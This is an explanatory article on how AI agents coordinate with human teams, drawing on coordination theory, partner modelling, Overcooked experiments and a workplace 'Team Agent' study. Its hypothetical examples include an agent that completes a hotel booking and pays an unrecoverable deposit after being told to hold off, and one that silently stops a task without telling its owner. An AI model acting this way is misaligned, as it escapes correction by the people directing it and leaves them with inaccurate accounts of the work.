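# How AI Agents Should Coordinate with Human Members of Teams and Services

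## What coordination requires of a team member

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over several steps, such as sending messages or booking appointments, rather than only answering prompts. Many agents now work inside groups of people, where they take part in the team's chat and edit its documents. Research on how they should fit in draws on older work in management and computer science about how organisations divide up tasks, and in psychology about how people talk and act together. Both start from the fact that what one member of a group does changes what the others can do.

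Suppose a team of six is organising a two-day conference for 120 people. Ruth leads it. Olek deals with the speakers, Hanne designs everything printed, Dev runs the venue, Marta keeps the budget, and Joon handles registration and catering. An AI agent is in their group chat, where any of the six can give it work. It can send email, book rooms and edit the shared files.

Hanne's time is a limited resource shared among four colleagues, and the agent can use it up quickly if it turns every passing remark about a poster into a request. Olek's and Hanne's work also has to happen in a set order, because the programme can't go to the printer until the speakers have confirmed. Three different people produce the programme, the room plan and the lunch order, and even if each document is good on its own, the times and numbers in all three have to agree.

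### Managing dependencies

*The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (Malone and Crowston, 1994) defines coordination as "managing dependencies between activities", so activities that don't depend on each other need no coordination. It also notes that good coordination is nearly invisible, and that people tend to notice coordination when it fails, such as when a plane lands and has no gate.

The later *Tools for inventing organizations* (Malone, Crowston and colleagues, 1999) sorts the dependencies by how activities use resources. It distinguishes sharing (several activities use one resource), flow (one activity produces what another uses) and fit (several activities together produce one thing, as when different engineers design the engine, transmission and body of a car). Flow requires the right thing to be in the right place at the right time. Olek's speaker list must be finished before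 Hanne starts, it must reach her, and it must be in a form she can use. If an agent pastes the finished list into a busy chat at midnight, the list is ready in time, but it may not reach her or be in a form she can use.

There are several ways to manage each kind of dependency. A team can ration a shared resource by first come, first served, by priority, by budget, by a manager's decision or by bidding. An agent that simply forwards design requests to Hanne in the order they arrive has given the team a first-come rule that nobody chose. For fit, Malone and colleagues point to Boeing's total simulations and Microsoft's daily build, which bring the parts together early and often. The conference team could similarly check the programme against the room plan and the lunch order at regular intervals, and an agent could well take on that chore.

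A team could go further and let the agent assign all the work. In formal models that Malone and Crowston describe, centralised schemes for assigning tasks needed fewer messages than decentralised markets but were more vulnerable to the failure of a processor. The models leave out much of what matters in human organisations, especially motives and emotions, but the trade-off still applies. A team that routes everything through one agent sends fewer messages but can't coordinate its work when that agent goes wrong.

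### Joint activity and common ground

A list of dependencies shows what people have to coordinate, but it shows less about how they do so while the work is under way. The psychologist Herbert Clark studied this in conversation. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) uses the example of two pianists playing a duet. They have to coordinate content by playing the same piece by Mozart, and process by matching each other's entrances, loudness and tempo.

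In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) apply Clark's analysis to relay races, motorway traffic and football coaching. They object that the dependency definition leaves out how people resolve conflicting goals. This is slightly unfair to Malone and Crowston, who had counted the politics between conflicting interests as one way of managing dependencies, though it was Klein and colleagues who developed the point.

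Joint activity, in their account, requires that the parties intend to work together and that what each does depends on what the other does. Two musicians who play the same piece in different rooms are not playing a duet. Two researchers who each write half a paper and then combine the halves are working in parallel, though by the other account they still have the problem of making the halves fit together.

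Their best example, adapted from Cohen and Levesque, is a convoy of two cars. Bob doesn't know the way home from a party and plans to follow Alice, who does. If Alice has agreed to this, she drives more slowly than she would alone and skips the clever short cut. If a third person arranged it, neither driver is sure what the other has accepted. When Bob sees Alice turn down a string of side streets, he decides she is lost and gives up, and Alice circles back to look for him. An AI agent that carries messages between colleagues is often in that third person's position. It can tell Dev that Olek is happy with the new room and still leave each man unsure what the other has agreed to.

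The two drivers lack common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that participants share and know they share. Common ground lets people be brief. Klein and colleagues quote an anaesthesiologist who walks back into an operating room, looks at the monitors and says "Nice and tachycardic", meaning that the patient's heart is beating fast. The resident answers that this is better than "nice and bradycardic". The heart had slowed, and the resident's treatment had then sped it up too much. A few words were enough because both doctors knew the drugs, the patient and the operation, and each knew that the other did.

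The "know they share" part is harder to satisfy than it looks. On the strictest definition, a fact is common ground in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. For six people and an agent, the first four levels require 7 + 49 + 343 + 2,401 = 2,800 statements about who knows what. People don't keep track of all these statements, and the philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1969 that they rely instead on a shared basis, a public event from which each person learns both the fact and that the others have learned it too, such as Ruth announcing the new date in a meeting with everyone in the room.

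An AI agent may have access to every message in the channel, but the six people can't see which ones it has taken into account. And if the agent sends the new date to six private inboxes, each person learns the date but has no reason to think the others know it.

### Four demands on a team player

Klein and colleagues derive from this four requirements for each party in a joint activity. They wrote the list with people in mind and then applied it to software.

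The parties need an agreement to work together, usually unspoken, called the Basic Compact. It commits each of them to give up some short-term goals for the sake of the joint one, as Alice does when she slows down, and to tell the others before dropping out. Suppose Olek has asked the agent to chase thirty speakers for their abstracts. The agent reaches a sending limit after the twelfth email and stops without posting a notice. Olek believes the chasing is under way and finds out a week later that it isn't. It is doubtful that software can enter an agreement, but developers can build in the conduct that the agreement calls for. Here, a notice such as "I have stopped, eighteen are left" would have been enough. Giving up short-term goals is harder to build in if developers score the agent only on the speed or output of its own part of the work.

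Team members must also be predictable to one another. For a month the agent has drafted replies to the venue and left them for Dev to send. One morning, after the supplier has updated the underlying model, the agent starts to send them itself. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a new kind of difficulty. Older systems kept the same decision rules until somebody deliberately changed them, whereas the same agent can behave differently after a change to its model, instructions, memory or access to tools, sometimes without its users' knowledge. What Dev has learned about the agent may therefore stop being true. The agent must also be able to predict what people will do, so it needs a partner model, an estimate of what a particular person knows, wants and will do next.

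Team members also have to be open to direction, so that each can change what another is doing as conditions change. Suppose Ruth writes in the chat, "Hold off on the hotel, we may move the dates," when the agent is four steps into a booking. The agent checks for new messages only between tasks, so it finishes the booking and pays a deposit that the team can't recover. It would have obeyed the instruction ten minutes earlier, but being open to direction requires it to respond to instructions during a task as well.

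The last requirement is to maintain common ground. Klein and colleagues treat this as continuous work, in which people test what others have understood, update it, and repair it when it breaks down. Suppose Dev tells the agent in a private message that the fire limit for the hall is 90, and the agent changes the registration form. Joon, who hasn't seen the message, orders 120 lunches. Every record the agent changed is correct, but the six people now have wrong assumptions about what they all know.

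More recent advice for agents built on large language models covers many of the same points. Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues (2026), in *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams*, drew up 24 guidelines from a workshop with 15 experts and a review of 93 empirical papers, then refined them with ten more experts. Under these guidelines, an agent should tell its teammates what it can and can't do and, when it acts without being asked, fit in with how the team already works. They also call for people to correct an agent that strays from the team's goals. The experts thought the guidelines could help prevent failures of collaboration, but their opinion, though informed, doesn't show that teams following the guidelines do better.

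### Tool, assistant, teammate

Not every AI system at work has to meet these demands. Hanne's layout program is a tool, because only one person uses it and it does nothing until she does. A chatbot that drafts thirty reminder emails at Olek's request is an assistant. It carries out several steps, but it waits for his request and returns the result to him. Unlike the chatbot, the agent in the group chat serves several people, whose wishes may conflict, and it can speak or act without being asked, which makes it a proactive agent. An assistant can leave most of the coordinating to its user, who knows what the colleagues are doing, but an agent that acts unasked among six people has to do much of it itself.

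Most experiments on "human-AI teams" concern something closer to the assistant. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) classified 53 experimental papers, 34 of which paired one person with one AI. In 18 studies, the human's job was to accept or reject the AI's recommendation. The paper identified five quite different types of team and found that the usual definitions gave no practical way to tell a teammate from a tool. Results from studies in which a person checks an AI's image labels may not apply to the conference team.

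Commercial AI agents have moved into workspaces that teams share. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of an agent used in real workplace teams, describes a shift from single-user tools that wait for instructions to proactive systems with many users, such as Claude Tag, Grok Bot and Slackbot. In August 2026 Slack launched Slack Code, which puts coding agents into channels where a whole team can watch and steer them (Nuñez, 2026, *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal*). ChatGPT Space, a shared hub for work projects and agents, followed in September, and there are plans to bring ChatGPT to Slack and Microsoft Teams (Holt, 2026, *ChatGPT Space is a shared hub for work projects*). Virtana now lets engineers in IT departments question its agents in a chat thread and approve a recommended fix there (Catugal, 2026, *Virtana brings AI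 observability agents to Teams, Slack*).

An agent can serve several people without acting unprompted. Virtana's engineers ask the agents questions and approve the fix, so the agents are close to an assistant with several users. The messaging service Ando gives its agents their own identities and lets them join channels and step into discussions unprompted. In *Cette messagerie veut faire des agents IA de vrais collègues de travail*, Legouge (2026) wondered whether this would smooth the work or merely add noise.

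Suppliers like to call such agents teammates, but researchers disagree about whether the term is appropriate. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that it misleads users because designers can't build systems that live up to it. He prefers "supertools" or "active appliances", which make clear that the system serves people's goals and that people stay in control. In its account of his position, the review *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) adds that the teammate image blurs responsibility and encourages designs that mimic human sociability.

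*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, considers his case but keeps the word. It grants that the AI systems of its day fell well short of a good teammate, but sees value in describing what a good one would do. A soldier relies on a helmet and a map, but they aren't team members because they have neither interdependent capabilities nor a shared understanding of the task. An AI system might have both, and if it did, decades of findings on human teams would be useful, including those on how members back each other up. The committee rejects the idea that membership implies equal authority or responsibility. Search dogs, for example, belong to rescue teams, though nobody expects them to search as a person would.

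*Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard et al., 2026) reports an experiment with more than 1,200 managers, who caught 18% fewer errors when the AI was presented as an employee. The share of accountability that fell on the individual dropped by 9 percentage points, and the share that fell on the AI rose by 8. The paper's explanation, which O'Donnell (2026) takes up in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, is that people delegate to an AI "employee" as they would to a person but don't supervise it as they would a subordinate. According to an account in Fortune (2026), the label also didn't make managers more eager to adopt the technology, which was part of the reason for using it.

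The experiment tested "employee", and "teammate" may be milder. Still, the result supports Shneiderman on his main concern, how a name affects the people who hear it. It doesn't address the committee's argument about what engineers should require of the system. A company could hold its agent to all four of Klein and colleagues' demands and still introduce it to the staff as software, with a named person who answers for its work.

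## Predicting people and being predictable to them

When a speaker misses the deadline for an abstract, Olek sometimes sends a reminder himself and sometimes leaves it to the agent. If both write, the speaker gets two reminders, and if neither does, the programme is late. The agent has a record of what Olek did on earlier occasions and can use it to estimate what he will do this time.

### Building and using a partner model

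Research on "ad hoc teamwork" studies how an agent can cooperate with partners it hasn't met before. To let the agent predict a partner's actions, developers write down several types of partner, each with a rule that gives the probability of every action in every situation. The agent starts with a probability for each type, observes the partner, and shifts probability towards the types whose rules best predicted what the partner did. According to *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022), this Bayesian updating is the dominant approach, and researchers commonly give all types the same starting probability.

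*E-HBA* (2019) gives the formulas for one version, called Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination. Let $\theta$ stand for a type and $H$ for the history so far, in which the partner has taken the actions $a_1$ to $a_n$. The probability that the partner is of type $\theta$ is

$$P(\theta \mid H) = \eta \, P(\theta) \prod_{k=1}^{n} p(a_k \mid H_k, \theta)$$

where $P(\theta)$ is the starting probability and $p(a_k \mid H_k, \theta)$ is the probability that a partner of this type would take action $a_k$ after the earlier events $H_k$. The constant $\eta$ makes the probabilities of all the types add up to 1. The agent then picks the action $x$ with the highest expected reward,

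$$E(x) = \sum_{\theta} P(\theta \mid H) \sum_{y} p(y \mid H, \theta) \, Q(x, y)$$

where $y$ runs over the things the partner might do next, and $Q(x, y)$ is the expected reward, now and later, if the agent does $x$ while the partner does $y$. In a team, this is the reward to the whole team.

Suppose there are only two types of organiser. A hands-on organiser writes to a late speaker himself in 80% of cases, and a delegator does so in 20%. The agent starts by assigning Olek a 50% chance of being each type. Olek writes in the first two cases but not in the third. A hands-on organiser would do this with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, and a delegator with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. The probability that Olek is hands-on is therefore 0.128 / (0.128 + 0.032) = 0.8, and the probability that he will write to the next late speaker is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

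Suppose one reminder is worth 10 points to the team, two are worth 4 because they annoy the speaker, and none is worth 0. The chance that Olek will send a reminder is 0.68. If the agent also writes, the expected reward is 0.68 × 4 + 0.32 × 10 = 5.92. If it leaves the reminder to Olek, the expected reward is 0.68 × 10 = 6.8, so it should not write. Before the agent had seen Olek do anything, the chance was 0.5, and writing was the better choice, with an expected reward of 7 points rather than 5.

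The method can fail when a person fits none of the listed types. For example, Olek might write to the speakers he knows and leave the strangers to the agent. If he knows most of the speakers, the agent becomes confident that he is hands-on, and the strangers never hear from anyone. The formula also gives old observations as much weight as new ones. If Olek writes to twenty late speakers in a row and then becomes too busy, twenty more will go without a reminder before the agent starts to write. Developers can shorten this delay by giving less weight to old observations.

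If each of six team members can be one of two types, there are 64 possible combinations. An agent can avoid tracking them all by estimating each person's type separately, but this treats the types as independent. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) notes that work in the field commonly makes this assumption. The assumption is doubtful for colleagues, who adapt to each other. For example, Hanne may be quick to start a layout only because Olek is usually on time.

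### Practising with copies and with strangers

Writing out types by hand is practical only for small tasks. Developers more often let an agent learn to work with partners through practice, and the easiest practice partner to obtain is a copy of the agent. This method, called self-play, has produced programs that beat human experts at Go and StarCraft. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) argued that self-play works in these games because they are competitive. A program that plans for perfect play does better than planned when a human opponent makes a mistake. In one of their small examples, it planned for 3 points and got 7. In a cooperative game, a human partner's mistake hurts both players, and in the matching example the program planned for 8 points and got 1.

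Copies that practise together can also settle on conventions that nobody else knows. In the card game Hanabi, where players give each other hints about their cards, one set of agents came to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human partner would understand at once.

Carroll and colleagues tested the argument in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, which has since become a standard test of coordination between people and AI. Two cooks in a small kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it for 20 shared points. Suppose one pot holds finished soup and another still needs an onion. The human is better placed to add the onion, and the agent to deliver the soup, but the human is visibly heading for the dishes. A self-play agent plans for a partner who makes the best move, so it also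 heads for a dish, and nobody adds the onion.

The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens and trained a model to imitate the players. One agent then practised with this imitation human, while others practised only with copies of themselves or with other agents. The researchers tested each agent with a second imitation human, built from separate games. The self-play agents had done very well with their own copies, but with this partner they struggled to match a program that only imitated people. The agent that had practised with the imitation human did much better. The pattern was the same, but weaker, with real players. A separate planning program also did better when it had an exact model of its partner, but with an inaccurate model it got stuck and could score much worse.

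Recording people for every new task is expensive, so later researchers used large groups of artificial partners instead. Their goal, which they call zero-shot coordination, is for an agent to work well with a partner it has never practised with. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) describes a method called fictitious co-play, in which developers train 32 agents by self-play and keep three snapshots of each: one untrained, one about half as good as the finished agent, and the finished agent. A new agent then practises with all 96 snapshots, so its partners include both beginners and experts.

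Partners who differ in skill may still divide the work in much the same way. *PopGen* (2026) paired agents with cooks who did only part of the job. With a cook who filled the pot but never started it, a self-play agent fetched a dish 22 times per game on average but served no soup, because it never started the pot either. When the partner did all the plating and serving, the self-play agent did almost nothing, and agents trained with fictitious co-play also failed to take over the cooking, but an agent that had practised with a more varied group put about five onions in the pot.

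An agent may also have to work with an unfamiliar person in an unfamiliar place. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 700 papers have used Overcooked to study zero-shot coordination, nearly all of them testing an agent in the kitchen where it trained. Zhang, Liang and colleagues varied both the partners and the kitchens. They also made their agent predict what the kitchen would look like one step later. Since that depends partly on what the partner does, the agent had to learn to predict partners too, and the researchers could read an estimate of the partner's skill from its internal state. The agent therefore modeled its partners without a list of types. In two kitchens where the agent hadn't trained, 73 people scored higher with it than with five rival agents, and rated it more adaptable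 and less frustrating.

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) likewise found that practice with varied, imperfect partners helped agents work with 40 human players. Besides points, the researchers measured collisions between the two cooks per soup delivered. Collisions are a more direct sign than points that the cooks failed to predict each other.

No set of practice partners can cover everything people do, and an agent that has practised with all kinds of partner may settle for a safe routine that works moderately well with everyone. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) therefore trained an agent to steer the team as well as adapt to it. They built a pool of artificial teams, trained with rewards for actions that made a useful follow-up by a teammate more likely, and gave each team a quality score between 0 and 1. They then trained a predictor to estimate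 from recent play how closely the current team resembled each team in the pool. The average of the quality scores, weighted by resemblance, estimates how promising the current play is, and the agent earned a bonus in training whenever this average rose.

Suppose the pool has three teams with scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. If play resembles these teams with weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, the weighted average score is 0.36. If the agent starts to leave onions where its partner can reach them, and the weights shift to 20%, 30% and 50%, the average rises to 0.64 and the agent earns a bonus proportional to the increase.

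Thirty people tested the steering agent, ten playing alone with an agent and twenty in pairs with an agent as the third cook. They were not allowed to talk. In a kitchen where ingredients had to pass along a chain, single players averaged 251 points with the steering agent, compared with 217 and 174 with two agents that had only practised with varied partners. In a kitchen where no one could finish a soup alone, teams of three averaged 479 points with the steering agent and 435 and 423 with the other two. The gains were clear in only these two of the six combinations of kitchen and team size. Sheng and Paleja acknowledge that the agent can only steer towards patterns in its pool, which may lack the ones people would prefer.

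*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, November 2026) complicates the case against self-play. In the study, large language models wrote players for Overcooked V2, a harder version of the game, as ordinary program code. The models could test their code only in games between copies, but were told to make it work with strangers. In one kitchen where the players had to develop a convention during the game, standard self-play agents scored 145 with their own copies and −81 with agents from a separate training run. Claude Fable 5.1's players scored 174 and 172, and GPT-6 Astra's scored 161 and 155. The strategies in the models' code included taking complementary roles and predicting how the partner would respond.

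Games between copies can therefore be enough if the developer is a capable language model that has been told the player will have to work with strangers. The study didn't include human players. Its closest substitutes were in Hanabi and included bots that other researchers had trained on records of human games. When the language models also received a written description of conventions that human players use, the players they developed did better with a bot that follows those conventions than earlier agents did. This suggests that telling an agent about a team's habits can save it from having to infer them.

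### Good scores without cooperation

Most of these experiments judge an agent by the team's score. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can mislead, because in many kitchens either cook can make a soup alone. The team may score well even if the person does most of the work or the two cooks ignore each other.

Their measure of cooperation describes each action by its preconditions and effects. Picking up an onion from the counter, for instance, requires an onion to be there. Two actions are interdependent if the effect of one player's action supplies a precondition for a later action by the other. The interdependence is constructive if the object ends up in a finished soup and doesn't just go back and forth. If a person puts an onion on the counter and the agent picks it up and cooks it, that counts as constructive interdependence. If the agent leaves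 the onion there, the measure records an unanswered attempt.

The researchers paired 36 students with four kinds of agent, all trained with varied partners. Cooperation was necessary in one kitchen, because neither cook could reach everything, and optional in the other.

| Agent | Optional: score | Optional: constructive interdependencies | Optional: attempts unanswered | Required: score | Required: constructive interdependencies | Required: attempts unanswered |
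|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76 | 1.9 | 70% | 57 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50 | 0.9 | 82% | 44 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41 | 1.4 | 81% | 61 | 12.1 | 41% |
| FCP (fictitious co-play) | 23 | 1.0 | 98% | 35 | 7.1 | 37% |

Teams with the COLE agent scored higher in the kitchen where cooperation was optional than in the one where it was required, though they cooperated only about a sixth as much. Across teams, score correlated strongly with constructive interdependence where cooperation was required (0.81) but only weakly where it was optional (0.19). Biswas and colleagues point out that a person may compensate for a partner that is idle or doesn't adapt, so judging the agent by the team's score can credit it with the person's effort.

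The agents also did badly with a scripted partner that kept placing onions on the counter for them to cook. Working separately is sometimes sensible, and a person may put an onion down just to free their hands, but this partner's intention was never in doubt. COLE achieved 0.6 constructive interdependencies in its games, where full cooperation would have produced 4.4. The fictitious co-play agent ignored every onion. In preliminary training runs, the researchers added a reward for constructive interdependence to the usual reward for soup. Cooperation rose and the scores stayed about the same, so the agents seem to have ignored their partners because nothing in training had rewarded them for doing otherwise.

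### Mistaken beliefs on both sides

People model the agent while it models them. Psychologists call the ability to infer what others believe, want and intend "theory of mind", and when both sides do it, researchers call it "mutual theory of mind". Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied this with an agent built on the language model GPT-4o mini in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024). The agent and a person made burgers to order in a shared kitchen. At regular intervals, a module in the agent wrote a short description of the person's habits, such as a preference for the most urgent orders, and the agent adjusted its plans to match. The researchers could switch this module off.

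The retained data came from 68 participants, each of whom played three games with the module and three without. The participants were also divided into four groups by who could send messages: both the person and the agent, only the person, only the agent, or neither.

The module made no significant difference to the team's best score, though people felt that the agent understood them better when the module was on. In an earlier test with a partner that followed fixed rules, the module had raised the average score from 115.5 to 136. The results likely differ because people, unlike a partner with fixed rules, can adapt to the agent and may make up for its failure to adapt to them.

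The group without messages scored highest, at 177 points without the module and 181 with it. The group with messages in both directions scored lowest, at 164 and 165. Most people who could send messages sent fewer than one per game, and they complained that messaging took time away from cooking. They learned about the agent mainly by watching what it did. The game was fast, and both players could see the whole kitchen. Dev and Olek can't see each other's work and have more time to read, so these results don't show that an office team should do without messages.

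Colleagues who can't see each other can easily be wrong about each other's plans. Dev may think Joon has ordered the chairs, while Joon thinks they come with the hall and that Dev has dealt with it. Each man's plan makes sense given what he believes, but no chairs arrive. MIT AeroAstro's *AI assistant monitors teamwork to promote effective collaboration* describes a coordinator built for this kind of problem. Its developer, Yuening Zhang, had seen the problem on a research cruise off Hawaii, where crew members had different ideas of which tasks remained.

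The coordinator watches what team members do and infers their plans and what each believes about the others. If the plans are incompatible, it can correct a belief, tell someone what to do or ask a question. In a rescue, it might point out that a colleague has already gone to a certain room, or that nobody is covering part of the search area. In one simulation, a person picked a drink and a robot had to choose a suitable container. The coordinator sent the robot messages about what the person really intended, so the robot chose correctly.

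This goes a step further than a partner model, because Dev's mistake about Joon is what matters. But the coordinator chooses among beliefs that its developers listed in advance, so it could miss a misunderstanding nobody foresaw. It also takes a lot of computation, which the researchers want to reduce before they apply the system to real tasks. In a group chat, a coordinator would have to judge when a correction is worth the interruption.

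### When a better agent makes the team worse

People who work with an AI system learn where they can rely on it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a system that is 95% accurate at predicting which patients will need to return to hospital. Over a year, she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a system that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor may still trust its predictions for these patients and so make the wrong decision for some of them.

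The researchers tested this in an online game. Workers had to decide whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. They could accept the advice, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 if it was wrong, or work out the answer themselves for no gain. Someone who always accepted would break even on average, so workers could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed (on blue squares, for instance).

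Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised the accuracy of Marvin, the AI, from 80% to 85%. For some workers, the updated Marvin failed only on some of the objects it had got wrong before, such as small blue squares, and their teams did better after the update. For others, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously got right. Their teams did worse than teams whose Marvin had stayed at 80%, because the workers had to learn again when to trust it.

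Bansal and colleagues measure the problem with a compatibility score, the share of the cases the old system got right that the new system also gets right:

$$C = \frac{\text{cases that both systems get right}}{\text{cases that the old system gets right}}$$

Suppose the old system is right on 80 of 100 cases and the new one is right on 86. The new system is right on 68 of the 80 cases that the old one got right, so its compatibility with the old system is 68/80 = 0.85. In the other 12 cases, users wrongly trust the new system because they learned to trust the old one. The new system is also right on 18 of the 20 cases that the old one got wrong, but users who have learned to handle those cases themselves don't benefit until they notice the improvement.

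Under the game's payments, a user who knew the old system's errors exactly would accept its advice 80 times and earn 320 cents. If that user kept the same habits after the update, they would earn 68 × 4 − 12 × 16 = 80 cents, which is 240 less than before. A user who learned the new system's errors just as well would earn 344 cents, a gain of 24.

Compatibility can be very low in ordinary practice. The researchers trained prediction systems on 200 examples and then on 5,000, using data on reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. Accuracy improved every time, but compatibility ranged from 0.76 down to 0.40. At 0.40, the new system got wrong 60% of the cases the old one had got right. Developers can raise compatibility by adding a penalty in training for errors on cases the old system handled correctly. This reduces accuracy only slightly at first, but reaching very high compatibility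 reduces it more.

The score is harder to apply to an agent in a group chat because the agent's work often has no single right answer. But a team could have the updated agent repeat a sample of last month's tasks and see whether it still does well on the ones people had stopped checking. The score weights all old successes equally, but the ones that matter most for Dev are in work he no longer reads before it goes to the venue.

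### Keeping a shared understanding current

The work changes even if the people and the agent don't. Suppose Ruth wrote in the team's goal file in March that the conference is free to attend. In May, she and Marta decide in a meeting to charge a fee. The agent then drafts the invitations from the file. Everyone can read the file, but Ruth and Marta know that part of it is out of date, while the agent still acts on it.

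The Microsoft Research paper *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) defines "coordination continuity" as how far a group keeps a workable basis for acting together as its work changes. The researchers studied three groups over several months.

The first was a scientific team that had an agent ask its members questions one at a time before an analysis. Three people gave three different answers to one question, which exposed a disagreement they hadn't noticed. The team settled such points in discussion, but much of that discussion never reached the files the agent used. When people passed on code or analyses that an agent had produced, they often explained what it had done but not why, and a colleague from another discipline found it hard to continue the work.

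The second group, a machine learning team, relied on regular meetings. Between meetings, people came to interpret their shared objective differently, often without noticing until the next meeting. Agents made this worse by adding so much code and analysis that no one person understood all of it.

The third group, the researchers themselves, put their goals, plans and 186 meeting transcripts in a shared store that their agents could read. The agents looked first at the written goals, which the team often didn't update when its thinking changed in conversation. The transcripts might well have contained a correction, but it was hard to tell which material an agent was using.

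Lindley and colleagues describe a cycle in which a team builds a shared understanding, acts on it, gradually loses it and has to rebuild it. They suggest that systems should track the status of a document as well as its contents, such as whether a goal is still current, whether later work has replaced a plan, and who disagrees. Common ground needs this upkeep in any team, but agents can also act on an outdated file at any hour, without the conversation in which a colleague would have mentioned that things had changed.

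Checking every file with its owner before each step would be tiresome. The researchers recommend that an agent check mainly at "consequential moments", when it is unclear whether a document still holds and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to others. By that standard, the conference agent could draft an invitation from the March file for Olek to read, but it should ask Ruth whether attendance is still free before sending it to several hundred people. The researchers' cases are small, and one is their own team. Nobody has yet tested whether groups that follow the advice coordinate better.

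## Knowing who does what and who decides

The agent can follow the advice to ask Ruth before sending the invitations only if it knows that Ruth is the person to ask. Marta helped set the fee and Olek knows most of the guests, so either might answer the question, but the decision is Ruth's. To find the right person, an agent needs a model of each person's role, meaning the tasks that colleagues expect the person to do and the decisions the person may make.

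### What a model of roles contains

For each task, the agent needs to know who does the work, who owns the result (and so answers for it if it is wrong), who may approve it, who needs to hear about it, and who may see the details. For three of the conference team's tasks, the entries might look like this:

| Task | Does it | Owns the result | Approves it | Needs to hear | May see the details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
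| Printing the programme | Hanne | Ruth | Marta, for the cost | Olek, Joon | Hanne and Olek until it is finished |
| Booking an extra room | The agent | Dev | Marta, above €500 | Hanne, Joon | Everyone |
| Agreeing a speaker's fee | Olek | Olek | Ruth | Marta | Olek, Ruth, Marta |

The agent books the extra room, but Dev is responsible if it is too small. If the agent mistakes Dev's request for approval, it may spend money that only Marta can release. If it forgets to tell Hanne, her signs will send people to the wrong door.

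An organisation chart contains almost none of this information, because it only shows who reports to whom. In this team, it puts Ruth above the other five. File permissions only show what a person can open or change. Dev may be able to edit the budget because Marta once asked him to enter the venue costs, but that doesn't entitle him to approve spending.

Someone with the formal right to approve a decision may still have little control over it. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workplace AI in healthcare, finance and management, found that clinicians kept the final decision and were expected to question the AI's suggestions as part of their job. In the management cases, the organisation expected people to follow the AI's recommendation and justify any departure from it, so the researchers classed the AI as a manager. By the same reasoning, if Marta has to write a justification whenever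 she rejects a purchase the agent proposes, the agent has much of the authority that the table gives to her.

People may also want to change roles partway through the work. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) had 21 chess players share each move with an AI. On every turn, the player either chose the type of piece and let the AI move it, or let the AI choose the type and made the move. Players usually kept their role, but they switched when they wanted more influence over the game or thought the AI would handle one half of the job better. Similarly, Dev might leave room bookings to the agent for weeks and then want to choose the main hall himself.

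The simplest way to give an agent this information is to write it down. In a course on human-agent teams, Anthropic has teams draft a roster that states who leads each job, who prepares it, how often it runs and how the work is checked. Decisions that need judgment stay with a person.

### Team Agent

In a September 2026 study, Qadri and colleagues found that an agent called "Team Agent" often misjudged people's roles, even though it could read their team's chats and shared folders. The agent worked in more than 20 teams at a large technology company. It had its own account, like a colleague, and could file bugs, schedule meetings and message people without being asked. Over five months, it produced more than 11,000 responses. In June and July 2026, the researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 teams, deliberately including people who liked the agent and people who didn't.

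In one team, the agent tagged a vice-president in 16 separate engineering bugs. The researchers think it confused the vice-president's position in the organisation with a role in the work. The vice-president was senior to the engineers but didn't fix bugs, and the tags only added noise.

The agent also treated every file in a shared folder as equally current, and it cited old or speculative notes in discussions as if they were settled. When it found differences between successive versions of a document, it reported them as contradictions. One participant said the agent had left many comments saying that passages were wrong or needed updating. The next morning, developers lost working time checking the notifications. The agent needed to know who owned each document and could say which version was authoritative. It also turned casual brainstorming into documents that nobody had asked for or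 opened.

During lively discussions, the agent sometimes mistook a difference of opinion for a conflict and proposed a meeting when the people involved were happy to continue in the chat. One participant pointed out that such a proposal creates a social obligation, because somebody has to decline a meeting with a colleague that neither of them wanted. But another participant was glad when the agent suggested a meeting to end a long exchange. The agent could count the messages but couldn't tell whether the discussion was making progress.

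The agent's reactions could also confuse people about who was doing a task. When one participant asked for help in a group chat and the agent responded, colleagues stayed silent because they assumed someone was dealing with the problem, but the agent wasn't helping. A reply such as "I can't fix this, it still needs an engineer" would have made it clear that the request was still open.

Users disagreed about who should direct whom. One compared the agent to an intern with nine people telling it what to do. Some disliked taking direction from it, and several were shocked when it sent private messages about a colleague's tone. A few felt watched, and one thought his team might be using the chat less. But others wanted it to challenge them, as a good programme manager would, and one was pleased when it pointed out that his work had drifted from the team's plan. So a model of roles also needs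 to cover what the agent may ask of people.

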